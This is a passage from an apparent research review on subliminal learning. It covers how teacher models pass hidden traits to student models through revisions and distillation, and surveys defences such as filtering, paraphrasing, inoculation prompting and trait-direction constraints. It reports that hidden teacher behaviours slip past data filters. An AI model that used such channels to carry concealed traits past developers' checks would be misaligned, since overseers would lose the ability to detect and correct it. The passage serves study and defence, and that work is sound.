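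This makes strong transfer unlikely in BabyLM and in the CLAIR experiment, which both paired unrelated models. Transfer is more likely in *Constitutional AI*, because the model that wrote the revisions and the model trained on them were closely related.

### How a revision might carry a trait

The following is reasoning from these results, not a finding.

Suppose the teacher changes 20 tokens of a 100-token draft, and its choices lean slightly towards a trait. When the student imitates the revision, 80 of the target tokens are its own, which should dilute the trait's signal. In a preference pair, the tokens shared by the draft and the revision largely cancel, so most of the training signal comes from the teacher's changes. Preference optimisation could therefore undo much of the dilution. The signal is also less diluted when the teacher rewrites much of the draft, as in the CLAIR experiment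 and probably in BabyLM's early rounds.

A teacher's hidden traits should also influence optional edits more than necessary corrections. Any competent teacher would change "the dogs was" to "the dogs were", so that correction reveals little about the teacher. Replacing "ran" with "fled" is optional, so a trait could more easily affect it. If this is right, limiting the teacher to necessary corrections would remove much of the hidden signal as well as the visible habits.

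Researchers could test this directly by telling a teacher to love an animal, having it revise drafts by a student from the same base model, and discarding revisions that mention animals. They could then train separate students by imitation, by preference optimisation and by both, and compare them with students trained on a neutral teacher's revisions. Repeating the test with light edits and free rewrites would show how much keeping the student's own text reduces any transfer of the trait.

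### Which defences work?

Filtering or paraphrasing the text has worked poorly. Draganov and colleagues tested 11 defences that act on the training data, including a filter designed to detect the specific trait and a different model that paraphrased every answer. None stopped the transfer consistently. In *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities*, Prasanna, Tay and Westover (2026) removed every example that openly showed a teacher's hidden behaviour, but the student models still described that behaviour about as often as before.

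Using a teacher from another model family gives better, though incomplete, protection against hidden traits. Sharing a base model matters more than sharing a family. In Prasanna and colleagues' experiments, a 70-billion-parameter Llama transferred much less to an 8-billion-parameter Llama than to a student with the same base model as the teacher.

They also looked for ways to teach mathematics without passing on the teacher's favourite animal. They judged two methods effective, neither of which was paraphrasing. The first was *inoculation prompting*, which means adding a request for the trait to the training prompts so that the student associates the trait with the request instead of adopting it generally. The second was training for more epochs on fewer examples. Both methods kept the gains in mathematics.

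However, using fewer examples can lead to teacher hacking if the student trains on the same text repeatedly, and it may not stop hidden traits from passing on when the student learns from token probabilities. In that setting, Tang and colleagues found that a few hundred texts, each used many times, passed on about 90% as much of the trait as 20,000 texts did.

Other defences change the training itself. Liu, Dong and Fan (2026), in *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift*, limited how far the student could move along the internal direction associated with a trait. This cut malicious responses from 29.55% to 6.45% with little loss of accuracy on the main task, but the developer has to know which trait to look for. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) presents STIFLE, which doesn't require knowing the trait. So far its tests cover only one model, trained with LoRA, and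 it assumes the teacher shows the trait consistently across tasks.

*On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) focuses on penalising drift from the starting model. DPO already includes such a penalty, but it didn't prevent transfer in Magistrali and colleagues' experiment.

Gisler and colleagues suggest keeping a record of which model produced each text and testing that model for unwanted traits. A developer should also test the student, because Tang and colleagues found that teachers with about equally strong preferences could pass them on to very different degrees. These tests should look at the student's probabilities as well as its answers. In one run in *Subliminal learning happens at every rank*, the student almost never named cats as its favourite animal during the first thousand training steps, although the probability it gave to "cat" rose from the start.
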